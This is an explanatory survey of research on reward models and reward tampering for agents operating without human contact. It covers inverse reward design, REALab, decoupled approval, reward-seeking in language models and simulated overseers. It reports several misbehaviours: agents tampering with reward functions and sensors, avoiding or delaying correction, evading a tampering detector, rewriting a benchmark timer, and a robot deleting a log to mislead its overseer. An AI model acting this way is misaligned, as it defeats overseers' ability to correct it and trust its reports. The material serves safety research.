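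The search for high-reward clips missed one exploit. The curves rewarded being near an apple rather than eating it, so the researchers had added a rule that gave 100 points whenever the predicted reward rose to at least 0.7 and then dropped to 0.1 or less within 15 steps, as it does when an apple vanishes. The agent sometimes walked up to an apple, turned sharply away, looked back and did it again. The search had covered the reward model but not the added rule, so contractors had no chance to object to this behaviour. Any such search should use the complete reward that the agent will optimise.

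### Knowing when the reward model is ready

Reddy and colleagues suggest that the person stop labelling when the high-reward clips look good, the low-reward clips look bad, and the clips on which the ensemble's predictions differ are ones a person would also find ambiguous. This test is sensible and can be done without running an agent in the real world.

It was harder to apply in the 3D arena. In principle, Rahtz and colleagues could have watched the finished agent act inside the learned simulator, but the simulator didn't stay coherent for a whole episode. Apples appeared and disappeared, and long sequences sometimes turned into a jumble of colours. The reward model's error on held-out curves was also a poor guide to the agent's performance. The researchers chose the reward model's settings by running agents in the actual arena, which they admit would not be possible in a real application.

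This gap is serious for an agent about to lose contact, because its makers get only one attempt. The planner was also a fairly weak optimiser. Each choice of the best of 128 random plans corresponds to about 3.9 nats of KL divergence, and a stronger planner would be more likely to find the reward model's mistakes. Even this planner needed around 15 minutes on 50 machines to complete an episode of about 15 seconds.

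### Driving inside the simulator

*Safe Reward Learning from Human Preferences and Justifications* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026) describes DROPJ, a successor to ReQueST that keeps the learned simulator but lets a person drive in it. The simulator was fitted to 600 recorded drives of the car-racing game. A user drove in it ten times, for about half a minute each, and deliberately left the road on some of those drives. A person then compared pairs of clips from the user's drives.

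Speed was part of the reason. ReQueST's optimiser took more than three minutes to synthesise one 50-step clip, so a person would wait almost two and a half hours for 45 clips, while the ten drives took five minutes. The driven clips were also more varied. With the same kind of label, they led to higher rewards than ReQueST's clips at every number of labels tested.

DROPJ also records why a person prefers a clip. The person first says whether each clip is safe, and chooses between them only if both are. If only one clip is safe, the reward model's target probability for that clip is 100%. If both are safe, the target for the preferred clip is 75%. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the two scores meet the 75% target when they differ by ln 3, about 1.1, and training then stops pushing them apart. No finite difference meets the 100% target, so training keeps widening the gap between safe and unsafe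 clips.

Compared with using 100% for every preference, this reduced the car's average reward from 2,423 to 2,097 and its time on the grass from 6.3% to less than 0.1%. The car slowed down for bends. The figures are averages of ten trials in one game, but the labels came from real people.

If both clips are unsafe, the target is 50%, so the reward model learns nothing about which accident is worse. An agent that ends up in an unsafe situation despite its training would have little to guide it. With several hazards, people can set a separate target for each, but changing one target can affect how often the agent runs into the other hazards. In a version of the game with other cars and potholes, giving collisions slightly less weight led to more collisions, and the car also hit a few more potholes because the collisions pushed it into them. People who are still in contact can notice this and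 adjust the targets.

DROPJ also lacks ReQueST's best protection against overoptimisation, because the user drives before any reward model exists and so nobody sees what the finished model overrates. Before a long period without feedback, it seems wise to add a last round of clips chosen for high predicted reward, even though each takes three minutes.

### The given reward as evidence

A person can label lava only if it appears in a clip. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a designer who never thought of lava. She tests a robot on dirt and grass, writes a reward that works well there, and sends the robot somewhere with lava. A robot that optimizes the reward exactly as written may drive through the lava.

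They propose that the robot should treat the reward it was given as evidence about the reward its designer intended, and only for the environment she had in mind. Their assumption is that designers tend to choose rewards that produce good behaviour in that environment. By Bayes' rule, the probability that *w* is the intended reward is then proportional to

P(w) × exp(β V(w)) / Z(w)

P(w) is the probability of *w* before the robot sees the given reward. V(w) is the value, under *w*, of the robot's behaviour in the training environment when it follows the given reward. β measures how skilled the designer is. Z(w) adds up exp(β × value) over all the rewards she could have given. Without Z(w), a *w* would look more likely just for giving everything high scores.

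Suppose the training map has a route of six dirt steps and a shortcut of four grass steps. The penalty for each dirt step is 1 point. The designer can set the penalty for each grass step at 1, which sends the robot over the grass, or at 2, which sends it along the dirt, and she chooses 2.

If the true penalty for grass is 2, the dirt route has a total reward of −6 and the grass route −8. With β = 1, the probability that she would choose as she did is exp(−6) / (exp(−6) + exp(−8)), or 88%. If the true penalty is 1, the grass route's total reward is −4 and the probability falls to 12%. A robot that began by giving the two penalties equal probability should now give 88% to a penalty of 2. For a more skilled designer, with β = 2, it should give 98%.

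Neither route crosses lava, so the penalty for lava does not affect V(w) or Z(w). The reward therefore gives the robot no information about lava, however skilled the designer is.

### Planning around lava

Suppose the robot considers −10, 0 and +10 equally likely values for a step on lava. On the new map, it can cross the lava with two dirt steps and one lava step, or go around it with six dirt steps.

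| Value of a lava step | Through the lava | Around it |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −12 | −6 |
| 0 | −2 | −6 |
| +10 | 8 | −6 |
| Average | −2 | −6 |
| Worst case | −12 | −6 |

If the given reward has no entry for lava, a robot that takes the reward literally counts lava as 0 and crosses it. A robot that maximises the average over possible rewards also crosses the lava, so being uncertain does not help if the planner uses only the average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot sample many possible rewards and choose the route with the best worst case, which here is the detour. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes the aim as choosing actions whose reward varies little across the samples. The detour is worth −6 in every row, while the value of the lava route varies by 20 points.

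In the experiments on inverse reward design, the training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and 5% of each test map was lava. Robots that used the method entered the lava less often than robots that took their reward function literally. The method also helped against one kind of reward gaming. Two sensors agreed about the terrain in training, but in the test, some cells matched the target on one sensor and grass on the other. The literal robot went to these cells. The robot using inverse reward design chose a target on which both sensors agreed, because it couldn't tell from the training maps which sensor to trust.

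A harder version of the experiment is closer to a learned reward model. The robot received 50 numbers for each cell instead of a terrain name, and the designer fitted the reward to examples of dirt, grass and target. Inverse reward design still kept the robot away from lava when the reward was a weighted sum of the raw numbers. Both the literal and the cautious robots did worse when a classifier first sorted each cell into one of the three known types. The literal robot was more likely to enter lava because the classifier could mistake a lava cell for the target. The inference was harder for inverse reward design because it had to find a weighted sum of the raw numbers that matched behaviour planned on the sorted terrain, and estimate the uncertainty in that sum.

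The cautious robots in Mohammedalamen and Bowling's plant room also planned for bad cases, but they relied on disagreement between trained networks, and networks that share an error won't disagree about it. Inverse reward design derives the uncertainty from what the training environment contained, so it doesn't need networks to disagree. But it does need a description of that environment and a set of candidate rewards that includes something close to the true one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues considered only candidate rewards that were weighted sums of features. They note that if their robot saw terrain as red, green and blue values, probably no weighted sum of those values would represent the true reward well. The calculation also involves solving planning problems, which limits it to small environments.

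### When caution goes too far

If the unfamiliar terrain were gold worth +10, the robot in the example would still take the detour and end up 14 points worse off. It has no evidence to distinguish gold from lava, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot avoids both.

How timid the robot becomes depends partly on two technical choices. The first is whether it looks for a single worst reward for the whole route or a separate one for each step. Taking the worst case at each step is more cautious, but it also proved more reliable. Suppose there are three unfamiliar terrains, and each sampled reward has a one in ten chance of rating any given terrain as terrible, independently of the others. Out of 50 samples, at least one will almost certainly rate a given terrain as terrible, but there is only about a 5% chance that at least one rates all three that way. A robot that needs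 one sample to cover the whole route would therefore often miss a danger.

The other choice is the reference point for rewards. Adding a constant to every reward makes no difference to a robot that maximises the average, but a robot that plans for the worst case needs a reference point. If staying at the start always counts as zero, the robot stays put whenever it is very unsure. If the reference is the mix of terrain it travelled over in training, it tries to reproduce that mix. The second option worked best in the researchers' preliminary comparison, probably because the test maps still offered familiar routes. After a dust storm on another planet, there may be no familiar routes. The choice then matters a good deal, because a robot using the first reference would stay where it is, while one using the second would keep looking for familiar terrain.

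Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected the real benefit to come from asking the designer follow-up questions, and Hadfield-Menell later showed that uncertainty about the goal gives a robot an incentive to seek supervision. Nobody can answer the robot's questions once contact ends, but people could run the calculation beforehand on maps of where the robot is going and list the terrain whose value remains unknown. If the list includes lava, a single label would settle its value.

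## Agents that can alter their own reward

A reward model helps only if the agent leaves it intact, however carefully people prepared it. The model is stored in computer memory and takes its inputs from sensors, and a capable agent may be able to change both the model and its inputs. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) analysed when an agent would gain from doing this and how to design one that wouldn't.

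### What an agent can tamper with

An agent can tamper with the reward function itself, the program or network that turns information about the world into a number. Some versions of Super Mario have a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular series of moves. A capable agent could use this bug to set its own score.

An agent can also tamper with the inputs to its reward function. Everitt and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver, makes itself appear to be at its destination, and stops driving. A change to the inputs counts as tampering if the designers didn't expect it, as when a robot covers its camera lens. Turning its head also changes what the camera shows, but the designers expected that.

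In feedback tampering, an agent manipulates the judgements or updates that train its reward function. For example, an agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer might write its own update that always gives the maximum reward. Everitt and colleagues class this as a way of tampering with the reward function, because it changes the function. Feedback tampering is worth considering separately for an agent that may lose contact with people, because it normally depends on people still sending feedback.

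On one analysis, an agent has a reason to tamper with its reward if it is able to and if tampering would increase the reward it observes. One can check a design by drawing a diagram with arrows from each action to whatever it can affect. If no chain of arrows runs from an action through the reward function to the reward, the agent can't gain by changing the function. If there is such a chain, the agent might gain, but the diagram alone can't establish that it would.

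### Rocks and diamonds

Their running example is a small grid world with one diamond, two rocks, a goal area and a user. The agent moves objects by pushing them. The user wants the diamond in the goal area and the rocks kept out of it. At every step the agent receives

reward = D × (diamonds in the goal area) + R × (rocks in the goal area)

The reward parameters D and R are each either −1 or +1. Each has its own tile in the grid and changes sign when the agent stands on that tile. Both start with the wrong sign, D at −1 and R at +1. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects them to D = +1 and R = −1.

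Suppose the agent has 50 steps and everything in a plan reaches the goal area at the same time. The travel times in the table are made up. The intended total is what the agent would have earned with the correct parameters.

| Plan | Steps needed | Observed reward per step afterwards | Observed total | Intended total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the user, deliver the diamond | 10 | 1 | 40 | 40 |
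| Avoid the user, deliver both rocks | 20 | 2 | 60 | −60 |
| Avoid the user, flip D to +1, deliver everything | 25 | 3 | 75 | −25 |

Flipping the parameter gives the agent almost twice as much reward as delivering the diamond, but the user would have been better off with an empty goal area. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the best policy for a standard agent is to set both parameters to +1 and collect everything. They also count avoiding the user as tampering, because the designers were relying on the user to correct the parameters.

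The best plan depends on the length of the run. With these travel times, delivering the diamond earns the most reward in runs of fewer than 30 steps. Between 30 and 35 steps, delivering the rocks earns more, and in longer runs the agent earns the most by flipping the parameter first.

### Scoring plans with the present function

A standard agent expects its future rewards to come from whatever reward function is in place at that time, so it can gain by installing one that gives higher rewards. An agent that uses current-reward-function optimisation instead scores every simulated future with the function it has now. Everitt and colleagues trace the idea to a 2007 proposal by Jürgen Schmidhuber for programs that can rewrite their own code.

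Before anyone has corrected the agent in the grid, D is −1 and R is +1. Its current reward function gives the plan to flip D and deliver everything −1 for the diamond and +2 for the rocks at each step, for a total of 25 points over 25 steps. Delivering only the rocks earns 60, so the agent leaves D unchanged. If the parameters were already correct, the flipping plan would score −25 and delivering the diamond would score 40.

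With this method, the agent gains nothing by installing a more generous reward function. The method doesn't correct a reward function that was wrong to begin with, so this agent still has an incentive to deliver rocks.

### Protecting the function or ignoring changes to it

Someone else may still change the reward function later, and the agent will then pursue a different goal. It might push rocks into the goal area, then have to push them out again to make room for the diamond after the user changes its reward function. Everitt and colleagues call this time inconsistency and describe two ways for an agent to deal with it.

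One kind of agent takes future changes to its reward function into account when it plans. This agent is called TI-considering, though "protective" is a more descriptive name. In the grid, it can work out that if it passes the user, it will later deliver the diamond instead of the rocks. Its current reward function gives that future −40 points (−1 per step for 40 steps) and gives avoiding the user 60. Because avoiding correction scores 100 points higher, the agent goes around the user and collects rocks.

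The other kind of agent, TI-ignoring, plans as though it will always follow its current reward function, so it is indifferent to changes in that function. It expects to collect rocks whether or not it passes the user, so it takes the shorter path. If the path past the user saves two steps, it expects 64 points from that path and 60 from the other. It then passes the user, who corrects its reward function, and it delivers the diamond instead of collecting rocks.

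An indifferent agent doesn't seek correction, however. If the user stood well off its route, it would have no reason to detour. People would have to go to the agent or make sure its route led past them.

The guarantees for both kinds depend on assumptions that may fail outside a grid. The reward function must be private, meaning it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other people or machines could inspect it, the agent might change it to convince them that the agent will cooperate. The function must also score the state of the world, not which reward function is in place. For the protective agent, the function must carry no information about how the world works. Otherwise the agent might alter it just to learn from the user's reaction.

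Designers may not always choose deliberately between the two kinds. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that some variants of SARSA, an algorithm that learns from the action the agent actually takes next, are naturally protective. Q-learning, which learns from the best available next action, may be naturally indifferent. Planners like the one Rahtz and colleagues used with ReQueST score predicted futures with the current reward model, without predicting changes to it, so they are probably closer to the indifferent kind.

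### Agents that look for correction

An agent can also treat the user's feedback as evidence about the reward the user intends, as in inverse reward design. If it knows the user's correction is trustworthy, it visits the user as soon as possible, because the correction tells it which objects to collect. It gains nothing by making the feedback less accurate.

This creates a new problem by giving the agent a reason to get more information. Everitt and colleagues warn that it might forcefully interrogate the user. The agent also has to know how feedback relates to what people want. Its designers have to specify this relationship, because the agent never observes the intended reward and so can't learn the relationship from experience. If they get it wrong, the agent may dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative.

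A variant avoids specifying this relationship. The agent predicts what its reward function would have become if it had followed a fixed, harmless policy, such as going to the user and staying there. It then optimises that predicted function. Interfering with the real function doesn't help, because the prediction assumes the agent never interfered. But the agent must first have learned how the user makes corrections, which requires contact with the user.

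### Fake diamonds

None of these designs prevents the agent from tampering with the reward function's inputs. If the function counts diamonds in a camera image, a plan to cover the lens with pictures of diamonds will get a high score, whichever version of the function scores it.

In a second grid, the agent sees only four tiles at a time. It can add a fake diamond to its view by standing on a special tile, up to four in all, and the fakes stay in the same place in its view as it moves. The agent gets the most reward by collecting four fakes and walking to the goal area.

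Everitt and colleagues suggest basing the reward on the agent's belief about where the diamonds are. To predict what it will see if the pictures come off, the agent needs to keep track of the real diamonds, so a reward function that reads this belief correctly will not reward the agent for seeing the pictures. The reward function could also take the whole history of actions and observations as input and withhold reward after a visit to the picture tile, but somebody would have to design or train a function that detects the trick.

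Belief-based rewards can fail if the reward model is frozen while the predictive model keeps being retrained. The predictive model stores beliefs as lists of numbers, and retraining can change what the numbers mean. One version might represent 90% confidence in a state as (0.9, 0.1) and the next as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that still used the old encoding would then reward the opposite behaviour. Orsula and colleagues attribute the decline of their simulated space robots to this kind of mismatch, although their simulations involved no tampering. An agent that keeps updating its world model while out of contact needs some way to keep the reward model's inputs in the old encoding.

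### What loss of contact changes

Everitt and colleagues don't model a break in contact, so the following is reasoning from their model and not a result they report.

During the gap, the agent has no human feedback to influence. But misleading people even once, just before the gap, becomes more valuable to a tampering agent, because nobody will correct the resulting feedback until the gap ends. The agent could also forge an update during the gap if the update channel doesn't check where messages come from. A cryptographic signature on each update would prevent this as long as the agent can't access the key.

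After feedback stops, the agent can still tamper with the reward function and its inputs. In the grid, the user resets both parameters at every visit, which limits how long a tampered function can last. Without the user, a change made on the first day lasts until contact resumes. As the table showed, tampering that takes a lot of preparation also becomes more worthwhile, because the agent has longer to collect the extra reward.

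The agent's design matters most when contact resumes. Suppose a protective agent has both rocks in the goal area and expects another 100 steps of work after its user returns. Its current reward function gives 2 points per step for the rocks and −1 for the diamond. If it accepts the correction, it will replace the rocks with the diamond and score 300 points lower by that function. It would therefore put considerable effort into avoiding contact, and might delay its own reconnection if it could.

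Indifferent agents have no such reason, but they also don't guard the function against accidents. Everitt and colleagues say the choice between the two depends on whether it matters more to protect the function from accidents or to let the user change it. Both matter for an agent left alone for months. Radiation can corrupt a spacecraft's memory, for example, with nobody there to notice. It seems better to use an indifferent agent and protect the reward model with a separate device that restores it from a copy the agent can't write to. Everitt and colleagues don't expect isolation or encryption to hold indefinitely as agents become more capable, so this arrangement suits a rover better than a highly capable planner.

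Another way to reduce the risk is to stop the agent from learning. Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) note in *REALab* that an agent may have few or no opportunities to tamper if it learns only from data that people have already collected. A fixed policy can't learn a new way of tampering after feedback stops, but it can use one it learned earlier. A planner that consults a reward model at every decision can also find a way to tamper without learning anything.

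### Rewards stored in movable blocks

Kumar and colleagues built REALab to test for tampering in practice. Most simulators deliver rewards through a channel that the agent can't alter. In REALab, a 3D world that the agent sees in the first person, feedback passes through physical objects. These are usually two blocks, and the distance between them along one axis stores the reward. Rahtz and colleagues used the same idea in the arena where a standard agent pushed two blocks apart.

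Tampering can be temporary or lasting. One block moves whenever the system writes a new reward, so if the agent pushes it, the next reward puts it back in place. The other block is the reference point, and if the agent moves it, every later reading is wrong.

The main task is to collect small apples worth 1 point each and then stand on a sensor, which opens a door to a large apple worth 10. A standard agent ignored the apples, went straight to the blocks and carried them around. This was expected, because moving a block changed the reading by far more than an apple was worth. An agent trained to imitate a demonstrator left the blocks alone. A third agent received advice on the long-term value of each action and maximised that value one step at a time. It collected apples normally until its route passed close to a block, which it then picked up.

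Kumar and colleagues have no principled way to tell deliberate tampering from clumsiness, since an agent can knock a block over by accident. Instead, they measure how much the reading differs from the value the system wrote and compare agents with a baseline.

### Decoupled approval

A standard agent gets feedback only on the action it takes. If that action tampers with the feedback, the agent never gets uncorrupted feedback on it. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes a method that avoids this by separating the action the agent takes from the action it requests feedback on. The method builds on approval-directed agents, which take the actions their overseer would rate highest.

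At each step, the policy produces two actions independently. The agent carries out one and submits the other to a supervisor, who scores how good it would be, including its long-term consequences. Training adjusts the policy using only the submitted action.

For example, suppose the agent can work, which the supervisor scores at 1, or tamper, which the supervisor scores at 0. Tampering adds 10 to the next score the agent reads, and the policy currently chooses each action half the time. A standard agent reads 1 after working and 10 after tampering, so it learns to tamper. With decoupled approval, tampering inflates half of the scores by 10, whichever action the query was about. Scores then average 6 for working and 5 for tampering, so the inflation cancels when the two are compared and leaves the supervisor's real preference of 1 point.

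Uesato and colleagues prove that the cancellation works if tampering shifts all scores by the same amount. They concede that this assumption is too strong for many real settings. An action might raise only the scores for queries about that action, for instance by persuading the supervisor that tampering is acceptable. If the extra 10 points in the example applied only to queries about tampering, those queries would average 5 and queries about working would average 1, so the agent would learn to tamper.

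The method was tested on REALab's apple task. An episode counted as tampering if the reading was ever off by more than 10. Of the methods in the table, policy gradients adjust the probability of each action directly, while Q-learning estimates each action's value.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on true rewards that it can't influence | 6% | 14.8 |
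| Standard | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of the action taken, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |

The agent in the top row had nothing to gain from the blocks, so its 6% is the rate of accidental tampering. Decoupled approval with policy gradients reduced tampering to that level. Approval alone removed most of the tampering, because an agent that maximises approval one step at a time won't make a detour to the blocks. MONA, a later method, also combines short-term optimisation with approval that takes long-term effects into account.

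The detector's failure is a warning for anyone who plans to leave an agent with an automatic monitor. The detector was a neural network trained on examples of tampering, and it caught every episode with tampering when tested on a standard agent that was new to it. An agent trained against the detector learned to alternate between the two blocks and move each a little at a time. By the end of training, it tampered undetected in 46% of episodes. The policies that Rentschler and Roberts trained against frozen judges got past those judges in much the same way.

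### Why the method needs an overseer

Decoupled approval can handle delayed feedback, because the supervisor may answer queries after the agent has moved on. But the policy learns only from scores for its queries, so it stops learning when feedback stops. The scores also have to be accurate. The theory assumes a supervisor who knows the environment well enough to judge the long-term effects of actions the agent never took. In the experiments, a network trained on the true rewards served as the supervisor.

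A frozen approval model could answer the queries during a gap. Decoupling would still cancel a uniform shift in the readings, but an action the model overrates would get the same inflated score whether or not the agent carried it out. The approval model would also go out of date. Uesato and colleagues point out that the right score for an action depends on what the agent will do afterwards, so scores should ideally change as the policy changes. The model would also be stored in memory, where a capable agent might be able to alter it.

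The method is probably most useful before human feedback stops, to train a policy that hasn't learned to tamper. Uesato and colleagues leave open how such a policy would generalise to opportunities to tamper that training didn't include.

### Whether trained policies seek reward at all

The argument so far assumes that agents try to maximise their reward. Critics have objected since 2022 that reinforcement learning doesn't generally produce such agents. In the common methods that adjust a policy directly, reward strengthens whatever behaviour came before it, and the agent doesn't have to represent reward or want it.

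Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in the bin. Training strengthens whatever made the robot recognise rubbish, pick it up and drop it in. Later, the robot becomes clever enough to understand what the button does. If it pressed the button, it would strengthen its habit of pressing buttons and weaken its interest in binning rubbish. A robot that cares about binning rubbish therefore has a reason to leave the button alone, much as a person who values their work and family may avoid a drug because they know how enjoyable it is.

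The objection also applies to the argument that training must produce reward-seekers because it selects for high reward. If the robot earns reward only when rubbish reaches the bin, selecting for high reward selects equally for tidying up. Similarly, evolution selected for the spread of genes, but few people make that their aim. Theorems showing that learning converges on the reward-maximising policy don't settle the matter either, because they typically require the agent to try every action in every situation, which no real agent does.

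One reply to the objection is that it has little force for agents that plan. If an agent searches possible futures for the one with the highest predicted reward, predicted reward is its target by construction, and Everitt and colleagues' analysis applies more or less directly. This covers many agents that might operate out of contact with humans, such as an exploring robot that scores possible paths with an onboard reward model.

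A second reply is that training on varied tasks also rewards trying new things, so a capable agent may find the button by experimenting. The critics answer that an agent could learn to avoid experiments that would change what it values. REALab doesn't settle this. Its standard agent found the blocks and learned to carry them, but a policy with only a habit of moving blocks would behave the same way. The difference would show only in a new room where the reward was stored in something else.

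The original objection relied partly on timing, since an agent can't learn to pursue reward before it has a concept of reward. The strongest reply is that a language model has read about rewards, graders and reinforcement learning before its own reinforcement learning begins. If it sometimes reasons about how to satisfy the grader, training can strengthen that reasoning from the first step. Supporters of the objection now accept this point, but they still predict that ordinary training won't produce a model that puts the reward signal first.

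### Evidence from language models

Much of what people call reward hacking in language models fits the objection well. A model that hard-codes the answers to a program's tests has found an unintended way to pass, but it hasn't altered the grader. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tests language-model agents in existing grid worlds designed for safety research, and reports that reinforcement learning does not correct their failures. The paper attributes the failures to capable models optimising imperfect objectives. That is a reason to expect an agent with a frozen reward model to game it, whatever the agent is trying to achieve.

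Direct tampering seems to be rarer. When Anthropic tried to lead its Claude models step by step towards rewriting their own reward function, the models did so in far fewer than 1% of about 33,000 trials. However, a commenter on *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target* described a model that had to make a function run faster and overwrote the timer so that it returned zero. In Everitt and colleagues' terms, this is tampering with an input, because the score depends on the timer's reading. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents in one evaluation had taken a strong interest in how the evaluation's scorer worked, although the scorer was external to the agents.

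Such cases are weak evidence about motive, because a model whose goal is to do the task behaves the same as one whose goal is the grader's approval whenever the grader rewards the right thing. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two goals in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* by changing what models believed about the grader. They fine-tuned models on synthetic documents so that the grader's supposed preferences conflicted with what users or developers wanted, then measured how often the models followed each.

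The tendency to side with the grader generally increased during reinforcement learning. The researchers also tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that they had deliberately trained to reward-hack. Its behaviour shifted towards the grader's preference by 86% on average, compared with 33% for the unmodified model.

This is the best evidence so far against the claim that trained policies don't come to seek reward. It doesn't refute the strictest form of the claim, because satisfying a grader's criteria is different from seizing control of the grader, and the 86% comes from a model trained to misbehave. But a tendency to satisfy the grader may be harmful enough once people stop giving feedback, because the frozen reward model is then the only grader left. A policy that puts the grader's scores ahead of its developers' intentions would follow the reward model's errors even where it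 could recognize them.

### Testing for reward-seeking in advance

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* gives a reason to expect reward-seeking from at least some training runs. Seeking reward is a single, simple goal that works on every training task, and the model does not have to work out why reward is useful. The same argument applies to related goals, such as staying in use. A model with that goal would give up reward now to avoid being replaced later. It resembles the protective agent in the grid and could be just as hard to correct when contact resumes.

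It is unclear what a reward-seeking model would do where no reward exists. Redwood Research thinks it may well behave as if it were still in training, in case it is. The behavior of an agent that carries its own reward model is less uncertain, because the agent still has a reward to seek. Task length also matters, because a model that expects a reward after each short task has little time to gain control of anything, whereas one that treats its whole deployment as a single episode has months. An unbroken run without human contact could easily look to the model like a single episode.

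Before contact ends, developers can offer the model full control of its own weights and training in an isolated container, tell it the truth about its situation, and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. Redwood Research calls this an honest test. A model that cares only about its present reward should accept, even if it expects not to be deployed afterwards. However, it may not believe the offer, and a model that aims to stay in use would have good reason to decline. If developers train against a bad result, the model may learn to distrust such offers. It would then pass the test without giving developers a better idea of what it will do once nobody is watching.

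## Agents that consult a simulated overseer

Decoupled approval needs a supervisor to score the agent's queries, and she can't do that once contact ends. One proposal is to give the agent a model of her. The agent uses this model to predict how she would rate each option, then takes the one with the highest predicted rating. An ordinary reward model also predicts human ratings, but it learns only from labelled clips or answers. A simulated overseer can draw on everything the agent has learned about her, including how she reasons and what she has said on other subjects.

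### Approval-directed agents

Paul Christiano, the first author of the 2017 Atari experiments, proposed approval-directed agents in 2014. Such an agent shouldn't lie to its overseer, because she wouldn't want it to. His plan for building one was to have a person answer questions with the current model's help, train a new model to imitate the assisted answers, and repeat. Byrnes (2026), in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, doubts that this training method would work well but thinks the idea of an approval-directed agent may have merit.

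He explains its appeal with Abram Demski's distinction, in *Stable Pointers to Value II* (2018), between an "easy" and a "hard" problem of wireheading, which here means much the same as reward tampering. In the easy problem, the agent has a reason to edit its own utility function, and current-reward-function optimisation removes that reason. In the hard problem, a person does the evaluating, so the agent has a reason to manipulate or deceive her. An approval-directed agent applies the same remedy to the hard problem by scoring plans with her present judgement, before they have had any effect on her.

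Imagine a robot that looks after a polar research station through the winter. Its overseer is a biologist who keeps frozen tissue samples there, and no message can reach her until spring. Two samples thaw. The table gives made-up ratings out of 10 for two plans.

| Plan | Her rating when she returns | Her rating of the plan today |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the temperature log and report the thaw | 7 | 7 |
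| Refreeze the samples and delete the log | 9 | 1 |

A robot that maximises the rating its overseer will give in spring deletes the log, whereas an approval-directed robot reports the thaw because she would object to the deletion if she heard about it now.

Suppose a third plan is to fit a new thermometer and reset the system. The reset also erases the log, but the biologist might not realise that and give the plan an 8. The approval-directed robot would then choose it over the honest report. Using her present judgement removes the robot's incentive to change her mind, but it still gets the highest ratings by finding plans whose faults she overlooks.

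Byrnes also notes that no human could evaluate plans fast enough for the agent, even with a perfect radio link. A person considers several plans a second, which is millions a year, but useful AI systems would need billions or trillions of evaluations. The agent therefore needs a learned substitute for the overseer, which may not always agree with her. Byrnes adds that the substitute is limited by what the overseer knows. If the agent is inventing new technology, its plans may involve concepts she has never heard of.

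He sees human pride as a precedent. Suppose Alex admires Hugh, who values honesty. Hugh would be impressed if Alex tricked him into thinking Alex was honest, but imagining what Hugh would think of the trick puts Alex off. The admired person can even be dead or fictional, so an imagined judge can influence someone for a lifetime without any contact.

A commenter on the post asked what would correct the imagined approval if it diverged from what is good. Byrnes didn't claim to have an answer, and he has no plan for building such an AI. He notes that Alex is guided by his beliefs about what Hugh values, and those beliefs may be wrong. Alex has other people around him who may object, but the robot at the polar station has nobody to object until spring.

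### Predicting a judgement and searching for one

In the third month the generator fails. The remaining power can either run the freezers or keep the water pipes from bursting. The biologist never rated a choice like this, so a reward model fitted to her ratings of ordinary days would give unreliable scores. The robot's world model has also learned from her messages and the station's records. It might correctly predict that she would save the samples, which took ten years to collect, and repair the pipes later.

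Supporters of simulated overseers generalise from cases like this, arguing that a world model has to predict what people value in order to predict what they do. If it keeps predicting people well in unfamiliar situations, the judgements read out of it should stay accurate too. A separate reward model can fail while the agent remains capable, but an agent that consults a simulated overseer relies on the same model for its values and its abilities.

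Critics answer that the agent searches for the plan with the highest predicted approval, and so tends to choose plans that the simulation overrates. Suppose the simulation rates 999 plans in 1,000 as the biologist would and gives the other a higher rating than any good plan gets. If errors are independent, a robot that compares five plans has a 0.5% chance of finding an overrated one, while a robot that compares 5,000 has a 99.3% chance. Either robot will choose an overrated plan if it finds one.

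Both arguments hold in this example because they concern different plans. The world model is reliable for a handful of sensible options for the failed generator, but unreliable for the plan that scores highest in a long search. To keep the risk at 0.5% over 5,000 plans, the model could overrate only about one plan in a million. A robot out of contact should therefore probably compare only a few plans of familiar kinds, even if it has the computing power to compare many more.

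Supporters reply that every agent that chooses plans by predicted value has this problem, including one that counts the intact samples in each predicted future. Critics think the target still matters, because rewarding an agent for high ratings teaches it to make plans that persuade the rater, while an agent that cares about the samples would learn to make plans that preserve them. This seems plausible, but nobody knows how to reliably make an agent care about the samples.

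A policy that trains on the simulated overseer's ratings can learn to exploit errors in those ratings without deliberately searching for them, just as a policy trained on a frozen reward model can. Retraining the simulation on its own ratings could make this worse, as the collapse of the self-scoring language models suggests.

Even a perfect simulation may not help if the agent consults it only in training. In the video game CoinRun, researchers rewarded a policy for collecting a coin that always lay at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the policy still ran to the end. The reward was correct, but the policy had learned a different goal that fitted the training levels equally well. A planner that consults the simulation before each action avoids this failure, but its own search can then find plans that the simulation overrates.

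### The overseer as last known, or better informed

An agent also has to decide which version of its overseer to simulate. Suppose the robot discovers that one freezer failed in the first week and everything in it spoiled. The biologist, as the robot last knew her, believes this freezer holds half her samples and would rate switching it off as a disaster. If she saw the temperature log, she would tell the robot to switch it off and use the power to heat the pipes.

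The robot should clearly consult the better-informed version here, because it only has to predict how she would react to a simple fact. It is much harder to predict how she would judge after months of study. Suppose the robot has worked out a new theory of tissue preservation, which implies that the samples would keep better at a higher temperature. It would have to simulate her learning the theory, testing it and perhaps changing her mind. The robot has never observed her doing any of this, so the simulation is more likely to be wrong.

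The robot also controls what the simulated biologist learns. If it has ten relevant findings and can tell her about any selection of them, there are 1,024 possible briefings. A robot that seemed to be comparing five plans would be back to a large search, over 5,120 combinations of plan and briefing, and each combination is another chance to find an undeserved high rating.

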